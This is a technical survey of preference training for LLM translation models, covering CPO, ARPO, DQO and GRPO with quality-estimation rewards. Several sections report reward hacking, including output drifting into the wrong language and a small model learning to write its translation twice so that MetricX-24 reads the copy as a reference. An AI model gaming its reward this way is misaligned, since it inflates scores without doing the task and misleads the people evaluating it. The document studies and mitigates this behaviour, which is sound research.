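The assumption matters more than it seems to, because a policy that gives y⁺ a probability of 1 must give y⁻ a probability of 0, which makes c zero and the constant infinite. Without the constant, the quantity that L_prefer bounds is just β · (log π(y⁻ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x)). The theorem also doesn't apply to DPO as people normally use it, with the starting model as π₀. The better argument for the uniform reference is that it works about as well in experiments and uses half the resources.

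The last ingredient keeps the policy close to the preferred translations. Xu and colleagues add a limit on the KL divergence between π_w and the policy. Because π_w puts all its probability on y⁺, this reduces to the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on y⁺, and the full loss of contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) is

L_CPO = L_prefer − log π(y⁺ | x)

The second term on its own would be fine-tuning on the best-scored translation, much as in RAFT. CPO adds the comparison with y⁻.

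### One pair in numbers

If the model currently gives the preferred translation in a pair a log-probability of −20 and the dispreferred one −18, it is more likely to produce the worse translation. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, the input to the logistic function is 0.1 · (−20 + 18) = −0.2, so L_prefer = −log σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.80. The table compares this case with two possible outcomes of training.

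| log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | L_prefer | −log π(y⁺) | L_CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −18 | 0.80 | 20 | 20.80 |
| −15 | −20 | 0.47 | 15 | 15.47 |
| −30 | −35 | 0.47 | 30 | 30.47 |

In the second row, the good translation has become more probable and the bad one less probable, as a developer would hope. In the third row, both have become much less probable, but L_prefer is the same because it depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. A model could get there by moving probability to some other text, which may be worse than either translation. The likelihood term prevents this by giving the third row a much higher loss than the first.

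As written, the formula also gives the likelihood term much more influence than L_prefer on the preferred translation. In the first row, raising log π(y⁺) by 1 lowers the likelihood term by 1 and L_prefer by only about 0.055. Training code commonly averages the likelihood over tokens, which for a 20-token translation would make the two effects nearly equal. Only L_prefer pushes down the probability of the dispreferred translation, and it has no minimum because a wider gap always lowers it a little further. How far the model moves therefore depends partly on when training stops.

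### Training and scores

Xu and colleagues trained only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model, and went through the data once in batches of 128, for only about 170 updates. The pairs stayed fixed throughout. *CRPO* (2025), a paper on choosing better pairs, points out that this makes CPO and similar methods sensitive to the quality of the pairs.

The main tests used WMT 2021 data for Icelandic and WMT 2022 data for the other languages. These are the averages for translation from English. "WMT winners" are the best competition systems in each direction.

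| System | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 82.05 | – | – |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 83.41 | 88.40 | 38.98 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.94 | 87.68 | 33.23 |
| ALMA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 82.48 | 87.00 | 31.87 |
| ALMA, fine-tuned on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 82.57 | 87.07 | 30.90 |
| ALMA with DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 82.27 | 86.77 | 30.87 |
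| ALMA-R (ALMA with CPO) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 83.34 | 87.74 | 27.03 |

ALMA-R has the highest scores on KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, the two models that ranked its training pairs. It beats GPT-4 by 1.9 points on KIWI-XXL but by only 0.06 on COMET-22, and it trails GPT-4 by 6 points on BLEU. It also scores more than 2 points above the human references on KIWI-XXL.

ALMA-R's BLEU scores were 4.8 points lower on average than the original ALMA's, and at least 3.7 points lower in each of the five languages. Xu and colleagues judged which gains matter using thresholds from Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who estimated how often a given difference between two systems agrees with human judgement. By these estimates, a gain of 1.24 on KIWI-XXL agrees 80% of the time, and ALMA-R gained 3.08. A BLEU difference of 3.35 agrees 85% of the time, so ALMA-R's larger drop in BLEU suggests that it got worse. Such estimates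 assume that a score relates to quality in the new system as it did in earlier ones, but training on a score can break that relation. This is a reason to doubt the estimate for KIWI-XXL more than the one for BLEU, although BLEU is the cruder measure.

Xu and colleagues give more weight to the QE scores than to BLEU, and one of their appendices is headed "Stop Using BLEU". Their best example is Czech–English, where the WMT winner had a BLEU score of 64.1, against 46.9 for GPT-4 and 44.4 for ALMA-R, but scored lower than both on KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. They suspect that the winner was trained on text very similar to the test set. That could well explain its high BLEU score, but not why a single model's BLEU score falls after training.

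Changes were smaller for translation into English. KIWI-XXL rose from 81.50 to 82.43 (GPT-4 scored 82.60) and COMET-22 from 84.59 to 85.21 (GPT-4 scored 85.63), while BLEU fell from 35.82 to 35.45.

On the WMT 2023 data, ALMA-R's average KIWI-XXL score over six directions was 78.97, compared with 76.00 for ALMA and 77.72 for the WMT winners. *X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, reports COMET-22 and BLEU scores for the same test. For English–Chinese, ALMA-R was 3.3 points ahead of TowerInstruct, a translation model half its size, on KIWI-XXL, but 0.6 behind on COMET-22 and 9.6 behind on BLEU. The two papers may have used slightly different versions of TowerInstruct, but a minor update is unlikely to explain such a large gap in BLEU.

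### Whether the translations improved or only the scores

The same QE models were used to label the training pairs and to evaluate ALMA-R, so it may simply have learned to produce translations that these models score too highly. Xu and colleagues raise this objection and offer three replies.

They point out that other metrics rose too, and that rebuilding the pairs with KIWI-XXL alone or XCOMET alone made little difference. For translation from English, labels from XCOMET alone raised the KIWI-XXL score to 85.43, compared with 85.87 for labels from KIWI-XXL itself. If ALMA-R had only exploited a fault specific to one of the two models, its score from the other would not have risen so much. But both models belong to the COMET family, as do CometKiwi and COMET-22, and a bias they share would raise all four scores.

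BLEURT, which is not a COMET model and compares translations with a reference, is a better check. It rose in all ten directions, on average from 75.0 to 76.0 from English and from 74.0 to 74.8 into English. A model that had drifted into vague or unfaithful paraphrase should have lost points here. The rise is good evidence that ALMA-R mostly preserved the meaning, though BLEURT too is a learned metric with faults of its own. (*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) later tested CPO across more combinations of metrics.)

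A weaker argument is based on the results of other training methods. Fine-tuning on the preferred translations and DPO both used data selected using the metrics, yet both lowered the KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores when translating from English. Xu and colleagues infer that it is difficult to raise a metric without really improving the translations, so CPO is unlikely to have done so.

Their own results weaken this argument. DPO failed because it lacked the likelihood term. In translation from English, adding that term raised its scores to 84.74 on KIWI-XXL and 93.53 on XCOMET, not far below CPO. Into English, the two methods scored almost the same. Plain fine-tuning also raised the scores into English; XCOMET, for example, went from 86.74 to 88.40. Even if these methods had consistently failed, that would show only that they were poor at raising the score, not how a successful method raised it.

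The strongest evidence comes from human ratings. Four speakers of Chinese and English rated ALMA's and ALMA-R's translations of 400 sentences from the 2022 Chinese–English test. Each rated 100 sentences and saw the two translations in random order. On a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R 5.16. The study reports win rates of 62.5% for ALMA and 77.8% for ALMA-R, but these count a tie as a win for both. The two tied on 40.3% of the sentences, and ALMA-R was rated higher on 37.5% and lower on 22.2%. ALMA-R therefore won on about 150 sentences and lost on 89, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

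BLEU fell from 25.5 to 23.2 in the same translation direction. So at least here, translations that people rated higher shared less wording with the reference, and Xu and colleagues are right that a fall in BLEU does not prove a fall in quality.

The human study covers only Chinese–English, though, which is a favourable direction for ALMA-R. BLEURT rose by 2.1 points there, more than in any other direction, and KIWI-XXL rose by 2.8, compared with less than 1 in each of the other four directions into English. Nobody rated translations from English, where KIWI-XXL rose and BLEU fell the most. The raters also compared ALMA-R only with the model it came from. The claim that ALMA-R equals GPT-4 or the WMT winners is based entirely on automatic scores, mostly from the models used to choose its training data or their close relatives.

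### What the near misses taught

Another experiment shows that most of the gain depended on the natural dispreferred translations. Xu and colleagues kept the preferred translations but replaced each dispreferred one with a damaged copy of the preferred one, made by randomly deleting words and swapping neighbouring ones. Training on these pairs raised the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English from 82.66 to only 83.13, while the original pairs raised it to 85.74. The XCOMET score hardly changed with the damaged pairs.

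Xu and colleagues take this as proof that good negative examples matter, since a model that already translates well learns little from being steered away from scrambled text. That is surely part of the explanation. But any reader can tell a scrambled translation from an intact one, whereas ranking two good translations depends on fine distinctions by the QE models. About 85% of the gain in KIWI-XXL came only with pairs of good translations, and CometKiwi and xCOMET were weakest at comparing such pairs in the WMT25 data. If the labels for these pairs reflect the QE models' biases as well as translation quality, a model trained on them learns both.

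Human labels might have helped to separate the two, but the 2,000 additional sentences were too few and the test was unsuitable. Adding them changed the average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English by 0.01, with a slight fall for English–German and a slight rise for English–Chinese. The evaluators had called about a fifth to a quarter of the comparisons ties, and Xu and colleagues report that they sometimes disagreed with the rest. The test used QE scores, so it could not have detected an improvement that only people would notice.

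### The same loss without QE labels

X-ALMA (October 2024), from the same lead researcher, extends ALMA to 50 languages but drops QE ranking "to avoid potential bias", since it also uses such metrics for evaluation. Its training pairs instead treat the reference as preferred and the model's own translation as dispreferred. Some of these labels are wrong, because the reference is not always the better translation. For languages with plenty of data, X-ALMA adds pairs in which a revision by GPT-4o is preferred.

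The new pairs show what CPO does when no QE score is involved. The table covers translation from English into a group of languages that includes Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Finnish. Every row after the first adds a round of preference training to the same fine-tuned model.

| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
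| DPO with the likelihood term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

CPO lowered BLEU by 4.3 points here, nearly as much as in ALMA-R, even though the pairs were chosen without QE models. Much of ALMA-R's drop in BLEU may therefore come from the CPO loss function rather than the QE labels. This fits the earlier results, where fine-tuning ALMA on the QE-selected translations lowered BLEU by only 1 point and the larger drop appeared with CPO.

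In *X-ALMA*, Xu and colleagues call the cause "over-rejection". Two good translations of one sentence share most of their words. When training lowers the probability of the dispreferred translation, it also lowers the probability of the words and phrasing the two share, and the model moves to a different wording of the same meaning. DPO without the likelihood term does nothing to prevent this, and the model stops translating properly, as in the third row of the worked example.

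Their remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimisation (ARPO), multiplies the dispreferred term in the CPO loss by a factor

τ = min( e^(1.5 · z) − 1, 1 )

where z is the difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token. If both translations in the worked example have 20 tokens, their averages are −1.0 and −0.9, so z is 0.1 and τ about 0.16. The push against y⁻ is then only about a sixth as strong. From a difference of about 0.46 upwards, τ is 1 and the loss is the same as in CPO. With the same pairs, ARPO raised BLEU by 1.3 points where CPO had lowered it, and it had the highest scores on both learned metrics.

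The X-ALMA paper also compares individual Chinese–English translations from models trained with CPO and ARPO against the references. Most of the CPO model's changes in wording are harmless, but a few alter the meaning. The paper does not report how many, and neither BLEU nor the learned metrics can determine the number.

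## Whether other measures agree after preference training

CPO lowered BLEU in both ALMA-R and X-ALMA, although only ALMA-R's preference pairs came from QE scores. The loss function therefore explains part of the drop. The pairs may matter too, since they depend on which systems wrote the translations and which metric ranked them. Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues varied both the systems and the metric in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, presented at WMT in November 2024.

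The researchers started from triplets like those used to train ALMA-R. Each contained a reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by the base model, which was the model to be trained. A metric ranked the three. CPO then used the best and the worst, while ordinary fine-tuning used only the best. They repeated the comparison with other ranking metrics, with one of the three sources missing, and with candidates from the base model alone.

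CPO consistently beat fine-tuning on the metric used to rank the preference pairs, but not reliably on other metrics. Learned and lexical metrics disagreed most, as they had for ALMA-R.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that when all the candidates came from the base model, the results were about as good as with several systems, and the metrics agreed with each other more. This is surprising if the purpose of including GPT-4 is to show the model translations it could not write itself. They collected no human ratings, so their finding concerns agreement among automatic scores.

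### How pairs can teach a style

A pair of translations from two different systems differs in quality, but also in every habit that distinguishes the systems. Suppose GPT-4 has some harmless habit, such as a preference for longer connecting words, that appears in 80% of its translations and 20% of the base model's. Suppose also that GPT-4's translation wins 70% of the comparisons, and that the habit itself has no effect on the score. These numbers are invented, but the rest is arithmetic:

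| Which translation shows the habit | GPT-4 against the base model | Two translations by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 46% | 16% |
| Only the dispreferred one | 22% | 16% |
| Both or neither | 32% | 68% |

In the mixed pairs, the habit appears in the preferred translation more than twice as often as in the rejected one, so training makes it more common. In pairs from the base model alone, the preferred and rejected cases cancel out. CPO's likelihood term strengthens the effect because it trains the model to reproduce the preferred translation word for word, including any habits it contains.

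Using the model's own candidates removes only those habits that don't affect the score. If the QE model overrates a habit, translations with that habit win more often, regardless of their source. For instance, CometKiwi's bias toward masculine forms would enter the pairs whether the candidates came from the model itself or from elsewhere.

Borrowed style can't be the whole reason for the fall in BLEU either. In most of X-ALMA's preference pairs, the preferred translation was a professional reference and the rejected one was the model's own. Learning to write like professional translators should, if anything, bring a model closer to the references in a test set, but CPO still lowered BLEU, by 5.6 points into English and by less from English. The size of the fall can also vary greatly with the loss, even on the same data. Xu and colleagues also tried KTO, which labels each translation as good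 or bad instead of comparing two. With a likelihood term added, KTO lowered BLEU by 2.9 points for translation into English, but left it almost unchanged for translation from English (26.5 before, 26.4 after).

### Leaving out one of the three sources

Dropping a source from the triplets changes what the remaining pairs compare. The win rates Xu and colleagues published for ALMA indicate roughly how much.

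Without the reference, every pair compares a GPT-4 translation with one from the base model, as in the table above. GPT-4 had the higher average score of the two in both directions, so the preferred translation would usually have GPT-4's habits. For translation from English, leaving out the reference also removes the source with the highest average score.

If GPT-4's translations are left out, each pair compares the reference with a translation by ALMA, the base model. For translation into English, ALMA's output usually scored higher than the reference on KIWI-XXL, so most pairs would train the model to prefer its own wording to the reference's. For translation from English, the reference usually scored higher, so the same rule for building pairs would more often push the model towards the professional translators' wording.

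Leaving out the base model's output has a different drawback. Both translations then come from outside sources, GPT-4 and a human translator, and the loss lowers the probability of text that the model may hardly ever produce. The model's own typical mistakes appear in the pairs only when one of those sources makes them too. Using only the model's own translations avoids this problem, because every dispreferred translation is then one the model produced.

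### Ranking the pairs with BLEU

Ranking preference pairs by BLEU, which a developer might try if learned metrics and BLEU disagree after training, gave noticeably worse results in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) than the paper's usual method, which ranks candidates by the average of a sentence-level and a document-level COMET score. Using only one of the two COMET scores made almost no difference.

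COMET was also one of the main measures used to evaluate those results, and this favours pairs ranked by COMET. The paper acknowledges the overlap and supports its method with human evaluations and a GPT judge, but these checks assess the method as a whole, not the choice between COMET and BLEU for ranking pairs.

### Direct Quality Optimization

Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, trained a model entirely on its own translations. Their main model was a 500-million-parameter NVIDIA system that translates from English into 30 languages. Most of the researchers are at LILT, a translation company. The work first appeared in September 2024, the same month as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study.

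Direct Quality Optimization (DQO) works in rounds:

1. Draw 8,000 English source segments and assign each one a target language from a list of five: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.
2. For each segment, sample 64 translations from the current model and add its greedy translation. That makes 520,000 translations per round.
3. Score them all with CometKiwi. The one with the highest score is the preferred translation.
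4. Choose the dispreferred translation at random from those that score at least 0.005 lower.
5. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss for eight passes, then start again with the updated model.

The experiments used five rounds. In every round, the loss compared the policy with the original model, so the penalty for moving away from that model did not reset.

The margin in step 4 discards comparisons in which the CometKiwi scores are too close to be reliable, but it is only 0.005. That is larger than CometKiwi's average penalty for a wrong date in the Greek test, but smaller than its usual gap between masculine and feminine forms. Picking the best of 65 candidates can also favour translations that CometKiwi overrates. The sampling limits this risk somewhat, because the model drew each token from its 40 most probable, narrowed to the top ones that together made up 80% of the probability, so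 very strange candidates were rare.

### Scores before and after DQO

Because the training optimised CometKiwi scores, Uhlig and colleagues used COMET-22, BLEURT and BLEU to check for reward hacking. The table shows the average changes in scores on FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES-200, with the learned metrics on a scale of 100.

| Target languages | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
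| 5 in the training pairs | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| 14 others from the same language families | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| 11 unrelated | +1.3 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 |

All four metrics rose after preference training, and CometKiwi did not rise more than the others, though gains on different metrics are not directly comparable. Results on a second test set were similar. If the model had mainly learned to exploit CometKiwi, that score should have risen more than the others, and BLEU should have stalled or fallen. BLEURT and BLEU are better evidence than COMET-22, which is related to CometKiwi.

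The exception was Hindi, for which Uhlig and colleagues report that BLEU fell by 0.4 on both test sets while all three learned metrics rose. Hindi was one of the five languages in the training pairs, and CometKiwi had the most direct influence on those languages. The drop is too small to mean much by itself.

The most unusual result is that languages outside the preference pairs also improved. Estonian, which is unrelated to any of the five languages in the pairs, gained 3.4 points on BLEURT, compared with 1.4 for German. This is partly because a model that learns from German pairs not to leave out half a sentence will probably stop doing so in Estonian too.

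Latvian spells foreign names as they sound and adds case endings, so George Clooney becomes "Džordžs Klūnijs". The original model did this only sometimes and left "Deng Xiaoping" unchanged, while the DQO model wrote "Dena Sjaopina". It could not have learned that spelling from any of the five training languages. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that the model had seen both practices in its original training data, which mixed good and careless translations, and that DQO made it favour features associated with good translation in general. If so, preference training can bring out knowledge that a model already has but uses inconsistently, as He and colleagues suspected of RAFT+.

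### What professional translators found

The human evaluation covered Japanese and Lithuanian, which were absent from the preference pairs and unrelated to the languages in them. Professional translators marked MQM errors in the model's translations of 100 segments per language from before and after DQO.

| | Japanese before | Japanese after | Lithuanian before | Lithuanian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
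| Major errors per segment | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Minor errors per segment | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Segments that were not translations at all | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average penalty per segment | 6.26 | 5.22 | 6.40 | 5.03 |

The penalty fell by 17% for Japanese and 21% for Lithuanian, and both drops are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012 and p = 0.001). A segment that is not a translation adds 25 points to the penalty, and the Lithuanian output had two fewer such segments after preference training, which accounts for more than a third of its drop. Excluding that category, the Lithuanian penalty still fell by about 15%.

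Uhlig and colleagues also separated errors that can occur in any language, such as omissions, from those that depend on the language, such as grammar errors and unnatural phrasing. Both kinds became rarer in both languages. This supports the Latvian observation with ratings from people who had no part in choosing the examples.

This is stronger evidence than ALMA-R's human study in one respect, because the translators marked specific errors instead of giving an overall grade. But nobody rated Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. If the model had learned a quirk that CometKiwi overrates, it would most likely show in those languages, which were scored only automatically.

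### RAFT with the same candidates

Uhlig and colleagues ran the same procedure with RAFT's update in place of DPO. Average BLEURT was lower, mainly because the model failed badly in French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The training pairs did not include French, Japanese or Korean, so the model may have generalised poorly to them. They did include Chinese, but a check of the Chinese pairs found none that were mislabelled. The researchers did not explain the failure.

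Both versions used the same QE model, number of candidates and sampling, so neither CometKiwi nor the restricted sampling can explain why DQO was safe. The reason may be that the DPO loss compares each pair with the original model, while RAFT makes no such comparison. But RAFT also lacks the dispreferred translations, and the experiment changed both at once.

### DQO and CPO on the same model

Uhlig and colleagues compared the two approaches by applying DQO to ALMA, the model from which Xu and colleagues had made ALMA-R. They used source sentences from the same FLORES data and updated the same small set of parameters. They translated the WMT 2021 and 2022 test sets with ALMA, ALMA-R and the DQO model, using greedy decoding, so the scores differ slightly from those in the ALMA-R paper. The scores are averages over five directions from English.

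| Model | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 81.89 | 86.37 | 74.07 | 29.86 |
| ALMA with DQO | 82.96 | 87.06 | 74.92 | 28.96 |
| ALMA-R (CPO) | 82.79 | 87.32 | 75.15 | 25.46 |

DQO achieved about four fifths of CPO's gain on BLEURT with one fifth of CPO's loss on BLEU. CPO lowered BLEU by 2.9 points for German and 4.0 for Icelandic, while DQO did not lower it for either language. A model can therefore score nearly as well on the learned metrics while staying closer to the references, so most of the drop in ALMA-R's BLEU score was avoidable.

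It is harder to tell which part of DQO is responsible. DQO took its candidates from ALMA alone, anchored its loss to the original model, renewed the pairs between rounds, and ranked candidates with a smaller CometKiwi model. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept CPO and changed only the candidates, the metrics agreed better. In X-ALMA, changing only the loss also made a large difference to BLEU. Both the candidates and the loss probably matter, but none of these experiments shows how much each contributes.

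DQO also requires far more computation to prepare its data. Five rounds on the NVIDIA model required generating and scoring 2.6 million translations, whereas CPO used about 20,000 pairs, prepared once.

The effect on BLEU also depends on the starting model. DQO raised BLEU for the NVIDIA model in 29 of 30 languages, but lowered it for ALMA by 0.9 points on average. For Chinese, BLEU rose by 2.1 points with one model and fell by 2.2 with the other, although the test sets were different. The NVIDIA model made about one major error per segment in the two languages that translators checked. Correcting an obvious mistake usually brings a translation closer to any reasonable reference. ALMA was stronger and made fewer obvious mistakes, so more of the change was probably in wording, which can raise or lower BLEU.

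### What a fall in BLEU can mean

Take the reference "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday." and two translations of the same source:

| Translation | Words and punctuation marks shared with the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The committee turned down the proposal on Monday. | 7 of 9 | 51 |
| The committee rejected the proposal on Sunday. | 7 of 8 | 71 |

The correct translation scores 20 points lower than the one with the wrong day. Replacing "rejected" breaks up several of the longer word sequences that BLEU counts, while an error near the end of the sentence breaks up fewer. If training led a model to write "turned down" where it usually wrote "rejected", BLEU would fall even though readers wouldn't mind the change.

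A fall in BLEU is good evidence that translations have moved away from the references' wording, but weak evidence about their quality. Lexical scores fell for both ALMA-R's Chinese–English translations and the Gemini translations selected by a single metric, but human ratings improved only for ALMA-R's.

The fall can come from harmless rewording, as in most of X-ALMA's CPO examples, or from output in the wrong language, as in the RAFT experiments. A large fall is therefore a reason to read the translations that changed.

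A rise in BLEU is more informative when training did not reward BLEU. DQO used no references, so its BLEU gains cannot come from optimising overlap with them. Human ratings confirmed that quality had improved in Japanese and Lithuanian.

Distance from existing human text is ambiguous in the same way. Uhlig and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter English–German model with DQO and measured its perplexity on its original parallel training data. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. Average perplexity rose from 7.2 to 9.4, while CometKiwi and COMET-22 improved. They take this as evidence that ordinary parallel data differs from what people want in a translation, since it includes misaligned sentences, old machine output and stilted human translations. That is plausible, but perplexity would also rise if the model had drifted into nonsense that CometKiwi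 happened to score highly, and nobody rated the model's German translations.

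## Reinforcement learning across 101 languages

DQO renewed its candidates five times during training. Reinforcement learning renews them before every update, so a fault in the reward can spread much faster. In *Mending the Holes*, first posted in March 2026, Yifeng Liu and colleagues trained translation models on source text alone, with MetricX-24 as the reward. When they used only that reward, the share of one model's output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. The same model improved when they added two checks.

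### Group relative policy optimisation

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each source, the current policy generates a group of G outputs, which receive the rewards R₁, …, R_G. Each output then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

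Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also compares each reward with an expected value, but it gets that value from a critic, a second network trained to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids the memory and training that a critic needs.

For token t of output i, let ρᵢₜ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it. GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

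min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Once a token's probability has changed by that much in the rewarded direction, changing it further brings no benefit until the policy generates new outputs. Every token in an output has the same advantage, so if a translation with a wrong date beats the rest of its group, the date becomes more probable along with everything else.

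One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows what the formula does with a faulty reward. The task is to translate into Chinese an English sentence in which the head of Ring recalls that he founded the company because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. The score for the correct translation is invented, but the other three are real MetricX-24 scores, with the sign flipped so that 0 is best.

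| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 | +1.69 |
| Correct Chinese translation (invented score) | −3.00 | −0.21 |
| Japanese translation | −3.59 | −0.69 |
| Chinese translation with made-up details | −3.70 | −0.78 |

The paraphrase raises the group's average to −2.74, so the update would make the correct translation less probable, even though it scores higher than the other two.

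Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. Suppose a group contains two masculine translations that CometKiwi scores at 0.80 and two otherwise identical feminine ones at 0.78. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 0.90 and 0.30. A small bias in the QE model can therefore have a large effect on training when the outputs differ in little else. If all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, however, every advantage is zero and only the KL term affects the update, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

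### Source text in 22 languages

Liu and colleagues ran their most detailed experiments on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open language model that translates between 101 languages. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and TranslateGemma-4B, a translation model from Google.

The training data were 254,000 news sentences in 22 languages, without translations, with 250 sentences for each of 1,016 combinations of source and target language. The researchers removed sentences of unusual length and those made up mostly of names. They also left out target languages that MetricX-24 does not support, and most of those written without spaces between words.

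They tested on FLORES-101, the predecessor of FLORES-200. They translated in both directions between all 101 languages and seven representative ones (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili), which gave 1,414 translation directions.

### What MetricX-24 rewarded

After training on MetricX-24 alone, some outputs were in the wrong language, some only paraphrased the source in its own language, and others added or omitted content. In a French-to-German example about workers who need their superiors' approval, MetricX-24 gave nearly perfect scores, on a scale that runs down to −25, to a French paraphrase (−0.37), an Italian translation (−0.35) and a German translation with additions (−0.29).

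(In the illustration that summarises these failures, one xCOMET score appears as −99.19. xCOMET scores cannot be negative, so this is presumably a misprint for 99.19. The paper writes MetricX scores with a minus sign, which may explain the slip.)

The table shows how common the problems became in LLaMAX's output. WALAR is Liu and colleagues' name for their method with both checks.

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens |
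|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 |
| MetricX-24, language check and word alignment (WALAR) | 4.44% | 65.2 |
| Human references, for comparison | 0% | 62.0 |

The figure of 92.43% suggests that the model was translating everything into a single language. If that language was one of the seven, it would be the right one for one in seven translations into those languages and for about one in a hundred translations out of them. Over all the test directions, 92.4% of the output would then be in the wrong language. MetricX-24's input doesn't name the target language, so the reward doesn't penalise a policy for using whichever language tends to score highest.

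This also makes the average length of 40 tokens hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues use length to detect missing and added content, but the same sentence takes many more tokens in some languages than in others. A model that switched everything to a language that needs fewer tokens would produce shorter output without leaving anything out.

He et al. saw wrong-language output spread the same way under RAFT and addressed it with a rule on language and length. The collapse in LLaMAX is more complete, even though Google had trained the QE model partly on synthetic bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Those examples evidently did not make the model give low scores to good translations into the wrong language.

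### Translations that supply their own reference

In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX-24 takes its input as a single string of text, in which the reference is optional. According to Liu and colleagues, the metric treated the second copy as a reference, so the translation matched it perfectly and scored highly whatever its quality.

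After training, the small model doubled its translations in 100% of cases, while Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX never did. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy generates. Small language models often repeat themselves, so some groups would have contained a doubled translation from the start, whereas a larger model may never have produced one. A small model can also gain less reward by translating better, because even its best translations are poor. If this explanation is right, a larger model could also learn to double its translations if it generated a doubled one during training.

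xCOMET also has an optional reference slot and could be open to the same trick. CometKiwi has none, so repeating the translation should not have the same effect on its score.

### Counting the words that correspond

The repaired reward adds a second score to the QE score:

r(x, y) = QE(x, y) + α · F1(x, y)

A language detector also checks the output, and the reward penalises any output that is not in the target language. F1 measures how completely the words of the source and the translation correspond. A word aligner, which is a program that matches words across languages, finds the m words of the translation that have a counterpart in the source. If the matches are one to one, then

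precision = m / |y|, recall = m / |x|, F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where |x| and |y| are the lengths in words. Added words lower the precision, and missing words lower the recall. Liu and colleagues set α to 20.

Suppose there are two translations of a ten-word source, one of them padded with six extra words that the QE model overlooks:

| | Padded translation | Plain translation |
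|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16 | 10 |
| Words with a counterpart in the source | 8 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.90 |
| QE score | −2 | −3 |
| Reward | 10.3 | 15.0 |

The padded translation has the higher QE score, but the plain one has a much higher combined reward. The combined reward also discourages the repetition seen in the small model. If a perfect ten-word translation appears twice and the aligner matches only one copy, F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 and the reward falls by 6.7 points. Repetition would increase the reward only if it raised the QE score by more than that.

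The length limits in RAFT+ require every translation to have a typical length, but under F1 a long translation can score well if all its words correspond to something in the source.

With α at 20, however, a change of 0.1 in alignment F1 is worth 2 points, as much as two minor MQM errors. The MetricX-24 scores of outputs for the same source often differ by no more than that, so the alignment score may frequently determine which output ranks highest.

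### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with three versions of the reward. They measured the results with xCOMET and with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for every language. In each pair of figures, the first is for translation out of the seven representative languages and the second is for translation into them.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
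|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.7 / 18.8 | 65.7 / 69.5 |
| MetricX-24 | 1.5 / 3.3 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 12.4 / 13.7 | 70.8 / 73.0 |
| WALAR | 18.1 / 20.9 | 70.3 / 72.4 |

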